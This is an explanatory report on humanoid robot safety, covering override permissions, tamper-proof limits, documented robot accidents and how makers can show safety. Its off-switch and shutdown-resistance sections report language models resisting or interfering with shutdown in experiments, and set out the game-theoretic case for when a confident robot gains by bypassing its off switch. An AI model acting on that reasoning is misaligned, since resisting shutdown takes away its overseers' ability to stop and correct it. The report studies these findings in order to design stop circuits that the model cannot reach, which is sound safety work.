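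For Digit, Agility is using Halos for Robotics, NVIDIA's computing platform and safety software. The platform has a "safety island", a processor that is physically isolated from the main AI computer and has its own power, clock and connections. In one reference design, AI software analyses images from cameras around the building, and a simple program on the island decides whether to slow or stop the robot. Other software discards out-of-date detections and checks for blocked cameras, poor lighting and unfamiliar conditions. If it finds a problem, the robot's onboard safety functions take over. As with Digit, the island can respond only to people the AI software has detected.

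The same design can also switch off a robot's onboard safety functions to prevent false stops. In NVIDIA's example, a driverless forklift slows to a crawl or stops inside a truck trailer because its onboard sensors mistake the cargo and walls for obstacles. When the building's cameras show that the forklift is in the trailer and nobody is in the loading area, the island mutes the onboard system. It reactivates the system when a worker enters or a camera's view deteriorates.

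TÜV Rheinland inspected this safety concept. NVIDIA says that safety and productivity are "no longer in tension" but gives no figures for either. Muting breaks the rule that other layers may tighten the robot's lowest-level protection but never loosen it. If the cameras miss a worker while the forklift is in the trailer, the island leaves the onboard system off, so a single error disables both safeguards.

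## Who can override the constraints or switch the robot off?

In the kettle design, one layer could tighten another's limits but not loosen them. The same rule suits the people around a humanoid. Anyone nearby should be able to stop it, but very few people should be able to loosen a limit, because a guest who stops the robot for no good reason only delays a chore such as the laundry, while one who needlessly raises its speed limit may cause it to hurt someone.

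### Who commands a home robot?

NEO is a home humanoid from the American company 1X. Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025) announced it in *NEO Home Robot* at $20,000, or $499 a month by subscription. According to 1X's product page, *NEO*, the robot works by itself by default, but the owner can book a "1X Expert" to guide it remotely through a chore it can't do yet.

SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech report, describes how this works. The expert, a 1X employee in the United States, can connect only after the owner schedules a session and then admits them by voice or phone. The expert wears a virtual-reality headset, watches through two wide-angle cameras in the robot's head and controls its movements. Light rings where the robot's ears would be change colour to show people in the room that a person is in control.

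Such sessions may be frequent at first. 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, acknowledged that remote operators will initially do most of the work, The Jerusalem Post reports. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* reports that Unitree, another maker, has told customers to expect remote operation for most tasks.

The table gives one reasonable way to divide the powers over a robot like this. It is an illustration, not 1X's policy.

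| Person | Stop the robot | Give it tasks | Tighten a limit | Loosen a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bystander, such as a guest or child | Always | No | Only to keep it away from themselves | No |
| User, such as a family member | Always | Yes | Yes | No |
| Owner | Always | Yes | Yes | Household settings only, such as closed rooms |
| Remote operator | Always | Only in a session the owner has admitted | For that session | No |
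| Maker | When it finds a dangerous fault | No | By software update | By software update, after new safety tests |

The stop button should work even when a child presses it as a game, and it should trigger a controlled stop so that the robot doesn't fall on her. Fewer people should be able to restart the robot than to stop it, because an owner checking from a phone at the office can't tell whether the way is clear as well as someone in the room can.

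The owner's power to loosen limits should cover preferences but not physical safety. For example, NEO's owner can mark rooms that the robot must not enter, and can reasonably unmark them later. 1X has initially blocked all cooking, according to SMARTmania. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* quotes Børnich as saying that the robot can't pick up very heavy, hot or sharp things. An owner who wants help with dinner has a motive to remove those limits, and a remote operator who wants to finish the job might have one too.

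The same limits should apply whether an AI model or a person is moving the arms. A robot still needs its force limits, safety controller and balancing software when a person controls it. A human operator understands what a knife is, but works from delayed camera images and may not notice a child beside the robot. In an early press trial, an operator controlled all of NEO's movements, and the robot still nearly fell while closing a dishwasher.

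The maker has more power over the robot's constraints than anyone else. Jang and colleagues advertise that NEO gains abilities with every software update, and such updates can also change its limits. 1X's factory can initially build up to 10,000 robots a year, so a faulty update could reach thousands of homes overnight. The maker can reduce this risk by sending each update to a small group of robots first and telling owners about any change to a safety limit.

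A maker also needs a way to halt a whole fleet if it finds a dangerous fault. But if someone sent that command by mistake, thousands of robots would stop at once, some while helping a person out of a chair. A safer command would have each robot finish or safely abandon its current task, then refuse new ones.

### Misuse by people with permission

A password doesn't help when the person who knows it intends harm. NEO's owner can pilot the robot from anywhere in the world with a phone app and a headset. The owner could use this to check whether the stove is off, but also to watch or frighten someone at home. The warning lights should therefore come on when the owner is piloting the robot, as well as when the company's experts are, and anyone in the room should be able to end the session.

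Access also has to end when someone leaves the household or the robot is sold. 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) forbid customers to resell the robot, but some robots will change hands anyway, and a contract can't stop a former partner from logging in. A reset that deletes every earlier account would deal with both cases, provided someone must be at the robot to perform it. The reset should leave the safety limits unchanged.

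Guests have the least say, because the owner can give a remote operator access without asking them. 1X promises to blur people in the operator's view, but SMARTmania points out that this doesn't hide letters on the table. Closing rooms to the robot protects privacy more firmly, but the robot then can't clean them.

In 2020, test versions of a Roomba robot vacuum photographed testers' homes to supply training data, SMARTmania reports. Contract workers in Venezuela who labelled the pictures shared some of them in private online groups, including one of a woman on the toilet. The testers had agreed to the data collection, and both companies involved said the sharing broke their contracts. Blurring images on the robot before sending them would give better protection than such contracts, because workers would never receive the unblurred versions. 1X says owners can refuse to let it use their data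 to improve its robot.

1X gave its own employees priority for the first robots from its factory, so outsiders have probably had little chance to test how well any of these controls work.

### Protecting the limits from tampering

NEO weighs 30 kilograms. 1X gives its walking speed as 1.4 metres per second and its top running speed as 6.2. Its kinetic energy is about 29 joules when walking and 577 when running at top speed. If a software setting keeps such a robot at walking pace indoors, anyone who can change it can raise the energy of a collision about twentyfold.

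*Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, V B and colleagues, 2026) reviews research in which people got around the rules in robots' language models by talking to them. Security researchers have also found flaws in commercial humanoids.

Defences designed for chatbots don't transfer well to robots. A chatbot's filter can look for harmful text, but Huang and colleagues point out that a command to move forward may be safe in open space and catastrophic near a person. A robot's defences therefore have to check each action against the robot's surroundings. The survey lists defences including better-protected instructions, a second language model that supervises the first, and enforcement of limits while the robot runs. Enforcement is the strongest of these, because a speed cap in the safety controller still holds after someone has manipulated the planner into ignoring it. RoboGuard, the guardrail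 described earlier, gains some of this resistance to manipulation by keeping the user's words away from the model that writes its rules.

Anyone who can change a stored limit can weaken it, so engineers can keep the limits in the safety controller's own memory, which the planner can read but not write to. The planner can request a lower speed limit when a child is near, and the controller accepts automatically. Raising the limit requires an authorised request and perhaps also a button press on the robot. Requiring the button press makes it much harder to loosen limits on many robots remotely.

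Signed updates protect the robot's software. The maker runs each update through a function that produces a short fingerprint, then signs the fingerprint with a secret key. The robot holds a matching public key, which can check signatures but can't create them. If someone alters even one character of the update, the fingerprint no longer matches and the robot rejects the update. The robot should also refuse to install older versions, since they may have a genuine signature and a known flaw.

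A signature proves who approved an update, but the update may still be unsafe. Anyone who steals the secret key can forge signatures, so makers can store the key in a device that never reveals it and require two people to approve each signing.

Secure start-up repeats the check each time the robot turns on. A small program in permanent memory verifies the next program before running it, that program verifies the one after, and so on up to the planner. If any check fails, the robot should load the last good version or refuse to move. This catches changes made while the robot was off, but it doesn't catch someone exploiting a fault while the robot is running.

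Each robot also needs its own key for identifying itself and receiving commands. If 10,000 robots share one key, a person who extracts it from a single machine can command them all. With separate keys, an extracted key gives access to only one robot, and the maker can cancel it without affecting the others.

Logs don't prevent tampering, but they make it harder to hide. The robot can record every remote session, stop and change to a limit, and link the entries together:

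hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

H is a fingerprint function and hₙ is the fingerprint stored with entry n. If someone deletes the record of a remote session, every fingerprint after it fails to match. An intruder with full control of the robot could recalculate the whole chain, so the robot should regularly send the latest fingerprint to a separate computer. The log should include names, times and settings, but it doesn't need video from inside the home.

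### Tesla's permanent chip

Elon Musk has proposed a stricter approach for Optimus, Tesla's humanoid. According to Teslarati, he described a "localized rom chip" that Tesla could not update over the air and that would respond when someone said "stop stop stop". ROM is memory that the robot can read but not rewrite. The Vibes (2022) reports that Tesla was also building in a tamper-proof stop button. These statements of intention don't establish that any Optimus has either feature.

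A chip that nobody can change remotely is safe from remote attackers, but the maker can't repair it remotely either. If the chip's speech recognition doesn't work for small children or people with strong accents, Tesla would have to replace the chip in every robot. It makes more sense to put only the simplest functions in permanent memory, such as the response to a button. A spoken command also helps someone who can't reach the button, but it may fail in a noisy room.

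Quartz reports that Musk also told the TED conference that Optimus would be mechanically slow enough for a person to run away from. Gearing that prevents a robot from running is better protection than any of the measures above, because an intruder can't change it with software. It also makes the robot permanently slower, and 1X instead built a home robot that can run.

### The off-switch game

The measures so far prevent people from loosening the robot's limits. Researchers have also asked whether the robot's own AI might have a reason to resist being switched off. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, says "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". If a robot's goal is to bring coffee, it has a reason to stay on even without a survival instinct, because switching it off prevents it from reaching that goal.

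Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, a paper that Russell co-wrote, study this with a simple model. The robot's goal is to do what is best for a person, but it is uncertain what that is. It has three choices:

- carry out an action at once, bypassing the off switch
- propose the action and wait, so that the person can allow it or switch the robot off
- switch itself off, which is worth 0

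Suppose the robot is considering an action that is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is worth:

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1

If the robot waits and the person always judges correctly, she allows the good action and stops the bad one. Waiting is then worth:

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

The robot gains 6 by leaving the switch alone, because her decision supplies information that it lacks. Now suppose she judges wrongly 20% of the time, whether the action is good or bad:

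0.7 × 0.8 × 10 + 0.3 × 0.2 × (−20) = 4.4

Waiting is still much better than acting. Acting would be the better choice only if she were wrong more than about 46% of the time. The result changes if the robot is more confident.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Wait for a perfect judge | Wait for a judge who errs 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 4.4 |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 6.8 |
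| 100% | 10 | 10 | 8 |

A robot that is certain gains nothing by waiting for a judge, even a perfect one. If the judge sometimes errs, it loses 2 points by waiting, so it has a reason to bypass the switch. With a 20% error rate, bypassing the switch becomes the better choice once the robot's confidence passes about 89%. The calculation assumes this confidence is correct, but it may be mistaken.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the person is rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is better whenever the robot thinks both good and bad results are possible. If the robot is certain of the result, waiting is optimal only if the person is fully rational.

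They also give a formula for the gain from waiting, Δ, when the robot's estimate of the action's value U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action of value U, π′ is how steeply that probability rises as U increases, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first part is the benefit of her information, which grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely her decisions follow the action's real value. The second part is the loss her overruling would cause if she pressed the switch at random. The robot has a reason to leave the switch alone when the first part is larger.

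The fixed 20% error rate may be too pessimistic, because people usually judge large dangers better than small ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a model in which mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. If a person in that model wrongly stops the +10 action 20% of the time, she wrongly allows the −20 action only about 6% of the time, which raises the value of waiting from 4.4 to about 5.2.

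### What the game leaves out

A robot can be too uncertain to be useful. A humanoid that asked before picking up each sock would be easy to correct but useless. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the designer's task as a fine balance between too much certainty and too little. In the 2016 simulations, uncertainty reduced the robot's usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from, which suggests the problem would be worse for a general-purpose humanoid.

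The game also covers only a single decision, in which the person is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source might have a reason to disable the switch, learn more, and decide for itself. Today's planners are language models, and their developers don't program them with an explicit estimate of each action's value to the user, so the theorems don't directly predict what they will do.

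Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a toddler riding alone in a self-driving car, who would be a bad judge of when to stop it. They think it would be irresponsible for the car to show her a big red off switch. That is sensible for a car in traffic, where stopping can be dangerous, but a home humanoid can usually stop safely, so it should stop even when a toddler presses the switch. In both cases, the designers should decide who gets a switch. If the robot decided by estimating each person's competence, it would be most likely to ignore people when it was overconfident, which is when they most need to stop it.

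### Why a model might resist shutdown

Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* describes a test in which a language model controlling a robot dog sometimes acted to avoid being shut down.

A related software-only test gives some idea of the cause. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes an experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had to solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown, which would prevent the model from handing in its answers. The team counted the model as complying only if it asked for the next problem immediately, so saving its work first counted as a failure. They ran each version of the experiment 1,000 times.

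| Instructions | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance mention of shutdown | 7% |
| Shutdown may happen, and the model must allow it | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, but the model will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, with shutdown only after the answers are in | 100% |

Whenever the model failed to comply in the second version, it wrote in its reasoning that it had to finish the task or at least save its progress. The clearer instructions also worked on two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, in 500 runs each. Google DeepMind concludes that the conflict between two instructions explains the behaviour better than a survival drive does, though it doesn't rule out a mild preference for self-preservation.

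A reader of the post objected that this explanation misses the worrying part. In the reader's view, the model still worked out that avoiding shutdown would help it finish, and the clearer instruction merely outweighed that reasoning. One of the researchers replied that reasoning about one task is different from a general tendency to stay switched on, and that the test gives little evidence of such a tendency. The difference matters less to someone trying to stop a humanoid, because the robot is just as dangerous whether it keeps moving to finish the dishes or to preserve itself.

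Clear instructions to allow shutdown don't always work, either. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, 2026) reports that some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs despite an explicit instruction not to. Models were also less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions and is where a robot maker would naturally put a permanent rule about shutdown. Google DeepMind found its own wording more effective than the clarified wording Palisade had used, so a maker would need to test the exact text on the exact model, and again after every update.

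Even if a stop command works in all 1,000 trials, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a fleet of 150 robots that each received 20 stop commands a day would have about nine failures a day.

### A stop circuit the model cannot reach

A maker can build a working stop without first establishing why a model resists shutdown. The stop button should trigger the safety controller directly. The planner can receive a notice that the robot is stopping, but it should be unable to cancel or delay the stop or change the controller's program.

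A humanoid's controlled stop also depends on its balancing software, so that software needs the same protection as the safety controller. Otherwise the planner could alter the software and interfere with the stop.

The planner also decides where the robot goes, and someone on the other side of a closed door can't press a button on the robot's back. A handheld radio stop solves this, provided the robot also stops when it loses the signal. Visitors won't have the handset, so the robot still needs a button on its body that they can find and reach.

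Clear instructions about shutdown are still useful because a planner that follows them can make the stop safer, for example by putting down a glass or letting go of a door handle before the power goes off. But the stop should work even if the planner doesn't follow them. A maker can test this by replacing the planner with a program that keeps sending movement commands, then pressing the stop button.

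## What has gone wrong with real humanoids?

Most publicly reported injuries from humanoids happened at shows in China, where small robots danced or performed martial arts close to an audience. Hardly any of these accidents seem to have led to a published investigation. Much of the evidence comes from short videos or from people arguing over compensation.

### A kick at a science museum

The best-documented injury happened on 12 November 2025 at a science museum in Xiangyang, in central China. A robot moved forward and kicked a five-year-old girl in the face while a staff member was controlling it with a remote, according to City News Service's *5-Year-Old Girl Loses 4 Teeth After Robot Kicks Her*. She lost four teeth and needed three stitches. The museum said that the operator, who worked for a contractor, had misjudged the safe distance and operated the robot wrongly.

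紫牛新闻's *5岁女童科技馆看表演遭机器人踢中面部，四颗牙齿脱落* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, describes a robot kicking a five-year-old girl in the face at a science museum, knocking out four of her teeth. The family and the museum disagree about the conditions. The girl's mother says security footage shows the robot taking two steps towards the children and spinning with one leg raised. She says there was no fence, warning line or attendant. The museum says the robot was in a training rehearsal, not a scheduled show. A kindergarten class was standing around it at the time.

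The family repeatedly asked for the operator's training records, the robot's logs and an investigation report, but by August 2026 had received none of them. The logs might show which command the operator sent and whether the robot carried it out correctly. Without these records, the explanation of operator error depends on the museum's account. The museum was negotiating with the contractor over liability, so it had a reason to blame the contractor's employee, although the contractor didn't dispute the account.

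The parties settled that month on undisclosed terms, according to another newspaper report, 羊城晚报's *宇树机器人踢掉女孩牙齿，涉事方回应：已与家属达成和解* (2026). The museum promised to review its safety risks and kept running shows with robots from Unitree, which made the one that kicked the girl. Neither newspaper quotes Unitree or mentions any change to the robot.

A fence would have made the operator's judgment much less important. Suppose a kicking routine carries the robot 0.6 metres forward and its leg reaches another 0.6 metres. Children behind a solid fence 1.5 metres away are out of reach. Without a fence, a child running towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second covers 3.2 metres during a two-second routine. If the robot can't stop partway through, the operator needs about 4.4 metres of clear floor before every kick.

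### Other accidents at shows

On 1 June 2026 a humanoid kicked a boy in the abdomen at an amusement park in Urumqi, in north-west China. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* identifies the robot as probably a Unitree G1 and notes that it was performing near children without clear barriers. The boy's mother said he wasn't seriously harmed. The database lists remote operation among the technologies that may have been involved, but nobody has established the cause. A spinning kick looks the same on video whether an operator triggers it or the robot plays a stored routine. The robot may have performed the kick as intended and hit the boy because he was standing in the way.

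A case in Chengdu in February 2026 looks more like a fault in the robot. *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (中国新闻周刊, China Newsweek, 2026) reports that a humanoid about 1.6 metres tall left its preset path, moved towards the crowd and knocked over an elderly spectator, who was bruised. The article doesn't explain why the robot went off course, but it may have made a small turning error. A robot that turns 5 degrees too far and then walks 3 metres ends up about 26 centimetres from where it should be, and further errors add to this unless the robot checks its position against something in the room.

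Mint's *When humanoid robot fell during Kung Fu China demo* reports that in March, a Unitree robot at a show in Shaanxi province approached the audience with its arms swinging and hit a boy in the face as it spun.

Infobae's *Cinco casos en los que un robot atacó a un humano* (2026), an Argentine round-up of viral videos, includes a humanoid that danced out of control in a California restaurant in 2026. It mentions that the robot had to leave after moving erratically at an event organised by Disney, but doesn't identify who was controlling it or what went wrong. The software may have failed, which would call for a repair, or someone may have started an ordinary dance in too small a space, which would call for a check on the space around the robot. In either case, staff need a way to stop the robot without grabbing it.

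### The robot that thrashed in a test

In 2025, a Unitree H1, a larger model than the G1, began thrashing during a test in China and knocked over the computer controlling it. *Unitree H1 Malfunction* (2025), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, attributes the thrashing to badly tuned software for restoring the robot's balance. The engineers regained control only by cutting the power completely. Infobae describes a video of what appears to be the same incident, in which the robot hangs from a hook at its head, doesn't react at first to a command, then swings its arms hard towards two technicians.

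The hook may explain why the balancing software made things worse. Balance control uses feedback, so the robot measures its tilt, moves to correct it, and measures again. If its feet are on the floor, a correction reduces the tilt and the next one can be smaller, but if the robot is hanging, pushing with its legs may not change the tilt, so the software keeps correcting.

Suppose a simple controller adds 0.5 newton metres of torque for each degree of tilt, 50 times a second. If a hook holds the robot at a tilt of 4 degrees, the controller adds 2 newton metres each time, and the torque reaches 100 newton metres after one second. The H1's controller may have worked differently. A controller trained by trial and error in simulation doesn't necessarily build up torque this way, but its output is just as hard to predict if the training never included hanging from a hook.

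Engineers could have prevented this by making the software check for weight on the feet before it starts balancing, and by setting low torque limits for tests. Cutting the power was a safe last resort only because the hook would hold the robot up. The OECD entry describes the event as an attack, but the robot had no target if the rebalancing explanation is right.

Even a basic stop button was not standard on humanoids at the time. Melonee Wise, then chief product officer at Agility Robotics, told an industry conference that year that humanoids lacked "that easy big red button e-stop capability", according to Tech Briefs (2025). Agility's Digit had such a button, but early versions fell when they lost contact with their safety controller.

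### Copied movements and apparent revenge

In December 2025 a Unitree G1 kicked an engineer while copying a person's movements. OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025) gives no sign of a serious injury. In this kind of remote control, software converts the position of the operator's limbs into targets for the robot's joints. If the operator kicks into empty air while someone is standing in front of the robot, the robot will copy the kick accurately and hit them, unless separate software checks the robot's surroundings.

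A video from an electronics shop in Saratov, Russia, is harder to interpret. Infobae reports that a customer pushed a robot's shoulder after it didn't return his handshake. A few seconds later, the robot took up a fighting stance and advanced on him, kicking and swinging its arms, until two employees held it.

The apparent revenge in the video has simpler explanations. The push could have set off the balancing software, although that normally reacts within a fraction of a second. The delay and the fighting stance fit better with a stored routine that someone started, by accident or as a joke. Some viewers thought the scene was staged. The robot's command log could probably show what happened, but there is no sign that anyone has released it.

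### The Figure lawsuit

Robert Gruendel was the head of product safety at Figure, the American humanoid maker, until the company fired him in September 2025. He sued in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* sets out his main allegations:

- In impact tests, the Figure 02 robot produced forces more than 20 times the human pain threshold, and more than enough to fracture an adult's skull.
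- A malfunctioning robot punched a steel refrigerator, leaving a gash about 6 millimetres deep and narrowly missing an employee.
- Employees stood near robots without the required barriers, training or reliable emergency stops.
- Figure dropped the certification of an emergency stop, and removed a physical safety feature because an engineer disliked its appearance.

Figure says that it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and that his claims are false. Gruendel says he received a raise and a positive review only weeks earlier. No ruling or settlement seems to have been reported by early December 2026, so the allegations remain unproven.

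The case may never settle how dangerous the robot was, because it concerns Gruendel's dismissal. One of the laws he relies on protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation, as the law firm DDG explains in *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025). He could therefore win even if his force figures were wrong, but if the court accepted Figure's reason for firing him, he could lose even with accurate figures.

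If the force figure is right, relying on a speed limit alone would make the robot too slow for most housework. In the spring model used earlier to turn force limits into speed limits, force is proportional to speed, so to cut the force by a factor of 20, a hand that strikes at 2 metres per second would have to slow to 0.1. Padding would help, since reducing the stiffness of the contact to a quarter halves the force. Figure could also allow high speeds only when nobody is within reach, but then safety would depend on detecting people, and Gruendel alleges that the robots couldn't do this reliably.

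### Which accidents could a written rule have prevented?

The table sorts the cases by their most likely cause. The last column lists measures that would probably have helped, whether or not the robot had them.

| Case | In control | Likely cause | Useful constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiangyang | Operator with a remote | Operator misjudged the distance (museum's account) | Fence; block on kicks when someone is within reach |
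| Urumqi | Not established | Boy was within reach of a kick | The same |
| Chengdu | Apparently a stored routine | Robot left its path, reason unknown | Fence; check on the robot's position |
| Restaurant | Not established | Not established | Stop control for staff |
| H1 test | Balancing software | Software badly tuned, perhaps for a hanging robot | Check for weight on the feet; low torque limit |
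| G1 test | Person whose movements it copied | Engineer was within reach | Person detection that can block a copied movement |
| Figure refrigerator | Not established | Malfunction with high force limits (alleged) | Lower force and speed limits; barrier |

A rule given to an AI model, such as "never kick near a person", would not have prevented the H1's thrashing. Balancing software works from joint angles and tilt, not written rules. The rule would not have stopped the kicks in Xiangyang and in the G1 test either, because a person chose those movements and no planner had to approve them.

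Nobody has established whether the robots in Urumqi, Chengdu and the restaurant were running a planner. A written rule would have had no effect on a robot that was only playing back stored movements. The rule could help in a future show where an AI model picks the moves and is given the audience's location. Even then, it would be safer to enforce the rule in the software that plays back the movements, where it would apply to an operator's commands as well as the model's.

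Preventing the show accidents would also be easier than achieving semantic safety. Before each kick, a scanner and a simple program could check whether anything is within reach of the robot's leg, without having to recognize a child. The check would sometimes cancel a kick because of a stray chair, but such false alarms are less of a problem in a show than in a warehouse.

### How complete is the record?

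In mid-2026, humanoid makers said they knew of no deaths or serious injuries caused by their robots, Mint reported. The girl in Xiangyang had lost her teeth about seven months earlier, but her case became widely known only in August. The makers may not have heard about it, or may not have counted it as serious, though the OECD's monitor later did.

None of the cases reported since then was fatal. In September, a Unitree robot being tested in China kicked out at an engineer and nearly hit his face, according to a Greek news report, iefimerida's *Ρομπότ εκτός ελέγχου ρίχνει κλωτσιές σε μηχανικό σε δοκιμαστική λειτουργία* (2026). In October, Unitree's new H2-X lost part of a leg when it fell during a side flip at a demonstration.

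Accidents with industrial robots at work can be better documented. In 2021 a robot that moved aluminium parts pinned an engineer at Tesla's factory in Texas. Infobae reports that an official document recorded a cut to his hand and established that someone had forgotten to switch off one of three robots. Witnesses gave a very different account, describing metal claws in his back and arm. The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm* cites a document from OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, about another injury in 2019. It gives the time of the accident and notes that the worker had entered the machine and closed its interlocked door.

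US employers must report deaths and the most severe injuries among their workers to OSHA, but that duty would not cover an injury to a child at a show or a near miss like the one Gruendel describes. In China, experts quoted by 中国新闻周刊 called for accident reporting and safety assessments for robots in public places. A park manager told the magazine that the industry has no common standard for shows and that precautions depend on each operator's self-discipline. Hong Kong's legislature discussed regulation after the Urumqi kick, according to TVB News' *China robot attack on a boy mid-show* (2026).

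Public databases fill part of the gap, but they depend on press reports. The OECD monitor uses AI to summarize news articles, and the summaries can mislead. OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026) attributes the Xiangyang injury to the robot's "autonomous or semi-autonomous behavior", although the museum and the family agree that a person was controlling it. The monitor's entry on the G1 that kicked an engineer classifies the event as an incident based on one article and as only a hazard based on another.

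Nobody can calculate an accident rate from such records, because there is no count of the hours humanoids spend near people. Those hours are probably increasing quickly. According to one forecast in 中国新闻周刊, China's robot rental market will grow tenfold in 2026, to 10 billion yuan. A rise in reported accidents therefore wouldn't by itself show that the robots were becoming more dangerous.

Near misses are the largest gap in the public record. They reveal the same faults as injuries and probably happen more often, but usually only the company knows about them. Gruendel alleges that Figure had no formal system for recording them when he arrived, which would mean that even Figure couldn't have counted them.

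## How can a maker show that the constraints work?

Since public accident records can't show how safe a humanoid is, buyers, insurers and regulators depend on evidence from the maker.

### Kinds of evidence

A mathematical proof covers every situation its equations describe, which no set of tests can do. But it rests on assumptions, such as an accurate map and motors that follow commands closely. If those assumptions fail once in 1,000 hours, the proof alone can't show that dangerous events are any rarer than that. A maker that relies on a proof about its safety filter also has to measure how often those assumptions fail on the real robot.

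Fault injection means breaking something on purpose and measuring the response. Engineers list the ways each part can fail, trigger those failures one at a time, and check that the robot reaches a safe state quickly enough. Ding and colleagues did this when they cut a Unitree G1's radio link 12 times. To claim with 95% confidence that a robot handles a fault at least 99% of the time, a maker needs 299 successes in a row, and for 99.9% it needs about 3,000. The trials should also include faults triggered mid-stride and under load, when stopping is hardest. Engineers can only inject faults they have thought of, and the team testing the H1 that thrashed on its hook probably hadn't thought of the fault that caused it.

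Simulation makes it practical to run many trials, but a simulated robot meets only the hazards someone has programmed, such as spilled oil. In the λ-Reachability tests described earlier, a network that missed 0.2% of coming failures in simulation missed 20% on a real G1. A maker can check its simulator by repeating a few hundred of the same trials on the real machine. If the results differ that much, simulated hours are useful for finding faults but shouldn't count towards a failure rate.

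During supervised hours, a real robot does real work while a person stands by to stop it. The supervisor makes the trial safer but also hides failures. Suppose supervisors step in 40 times in 10,000 hours, and replaying the recordings shows that the robot would have hit someone in four of those cases. The maker should count four dangerous failures, even though nobody was hurt.

### The safety case

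A safety case is a written argument that a machine is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. It starts with one main claim, splits it into smaller claims, and attaches evidence to each. For a humanoid working without a fence in a warehouse, part of it might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The robot detects anyone within 5 metres | Misses counted over many encounters | Lighting and clothing resemble those in the tests |
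| The safety controller orders a stop within 0.1 seconds | Calculation and fault injection | Nobody has changed its settings |
| The robot stops without falling | Real stops at every stage of a step, plus simulation | The floor is dry and the load is within limits |
| Nobody can reach the robot before it stops | Separation distance based on the slowest measured stop | People approach at no more than 1.6 metres per second |

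The case depends on all four claims being true, so one weak claim undermines it. The last column also lists what to monitor after the sale. For example, if the warehouse floor is often wet, the evidence for the third claim no longer applies there.

A safety case makes gaps in the evidence easier to find. One for Ding and colleagues' G1, for example, would have no failure rate for the balancing software to support its claim about stopping. A maker could still leave such a gap unmentioned, because it has an incentive to look for favourable evidence. An independent assessor should therefore try to prove the case wrong, as well as check that the paperwork is complete.

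### Performance level d

Engineers grade a safety function, such as stopping the robot when someone presses the stop button, by how often it may fail dangerously. A failure is dangerous if the function doesn't work when someone needs it. An unnecessary stop is usually a safe failure, though less often for a robot that can fall over.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
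| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |

The safety controller in the 2025 version of Agility's Digit met level d. At the highest failure rate allowed for that level, the function fails dangerously once in a million hours, or about 114 years of continuous use.

Engineers estimate how often the system will fail dangerously by adding up the known failure rates of its parts. If a sensor's hardware fails dangerously 2 × 10⁻⁷ times an hour, the controller 10⁻⁸ times and the motor drives 10⁻⁷ times, the total is 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ times an hour, which is within level d. The level also depends on whether the system has a backup channel, how well it detects its own faults, and how carefully the maker developed the software.

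This method works for parts that wear out or break, but a person detector can miss someone while all its hardware is working. In the earlier warehouse example, each robot passed a person 100 times a day and the detector missed one person in 10,000. Over a 20-hour day, that comes to:

(100 ÷ 20) × (1 ÷ 10,000) = 5 × 10⁻⁴ misses per hour

That is 500 times the upper limit of level d. To stay within the limit, the detector could miss at most one person in five million, even if the hardware never failed. The comparison is rough because many misses would be harmless, but the difference is too large for better hardware to eliminate.

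### How many hours are enough?

A maker can also estimate the failure rate from experience. If dangerous failures happen at random at a steady rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn). The highest rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ ≈ 3/n

According to infocity.tech, a Russian-language technology site, Agility's robots have worked more than 65,000 hours in warehouses and factories. If none of those hours included a dangerous failure, the upper bound would be:

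3 ÷ 65,000 ≈ 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour

This upper bound is 46 times the highest rate of dangerous failure that level d allows. The true rate could be far lower, but the hours alone aren't enough to show that. At the upper bound, a fleet of 500 robots working 20 hours a day would have a dangerous failure about every two days.

To bring the bound down to 10⁻⁶, the fleet would need three million hours without a dangerous failure. With 500 robots, that takes 300 days. Each failure along the way makes the task longer:

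| Dangerous failures | Hours needed to show a rate below 10⁻⁶ | Days for 500 robots |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million | 300 |
| 1 | 4.7 million | 474 |
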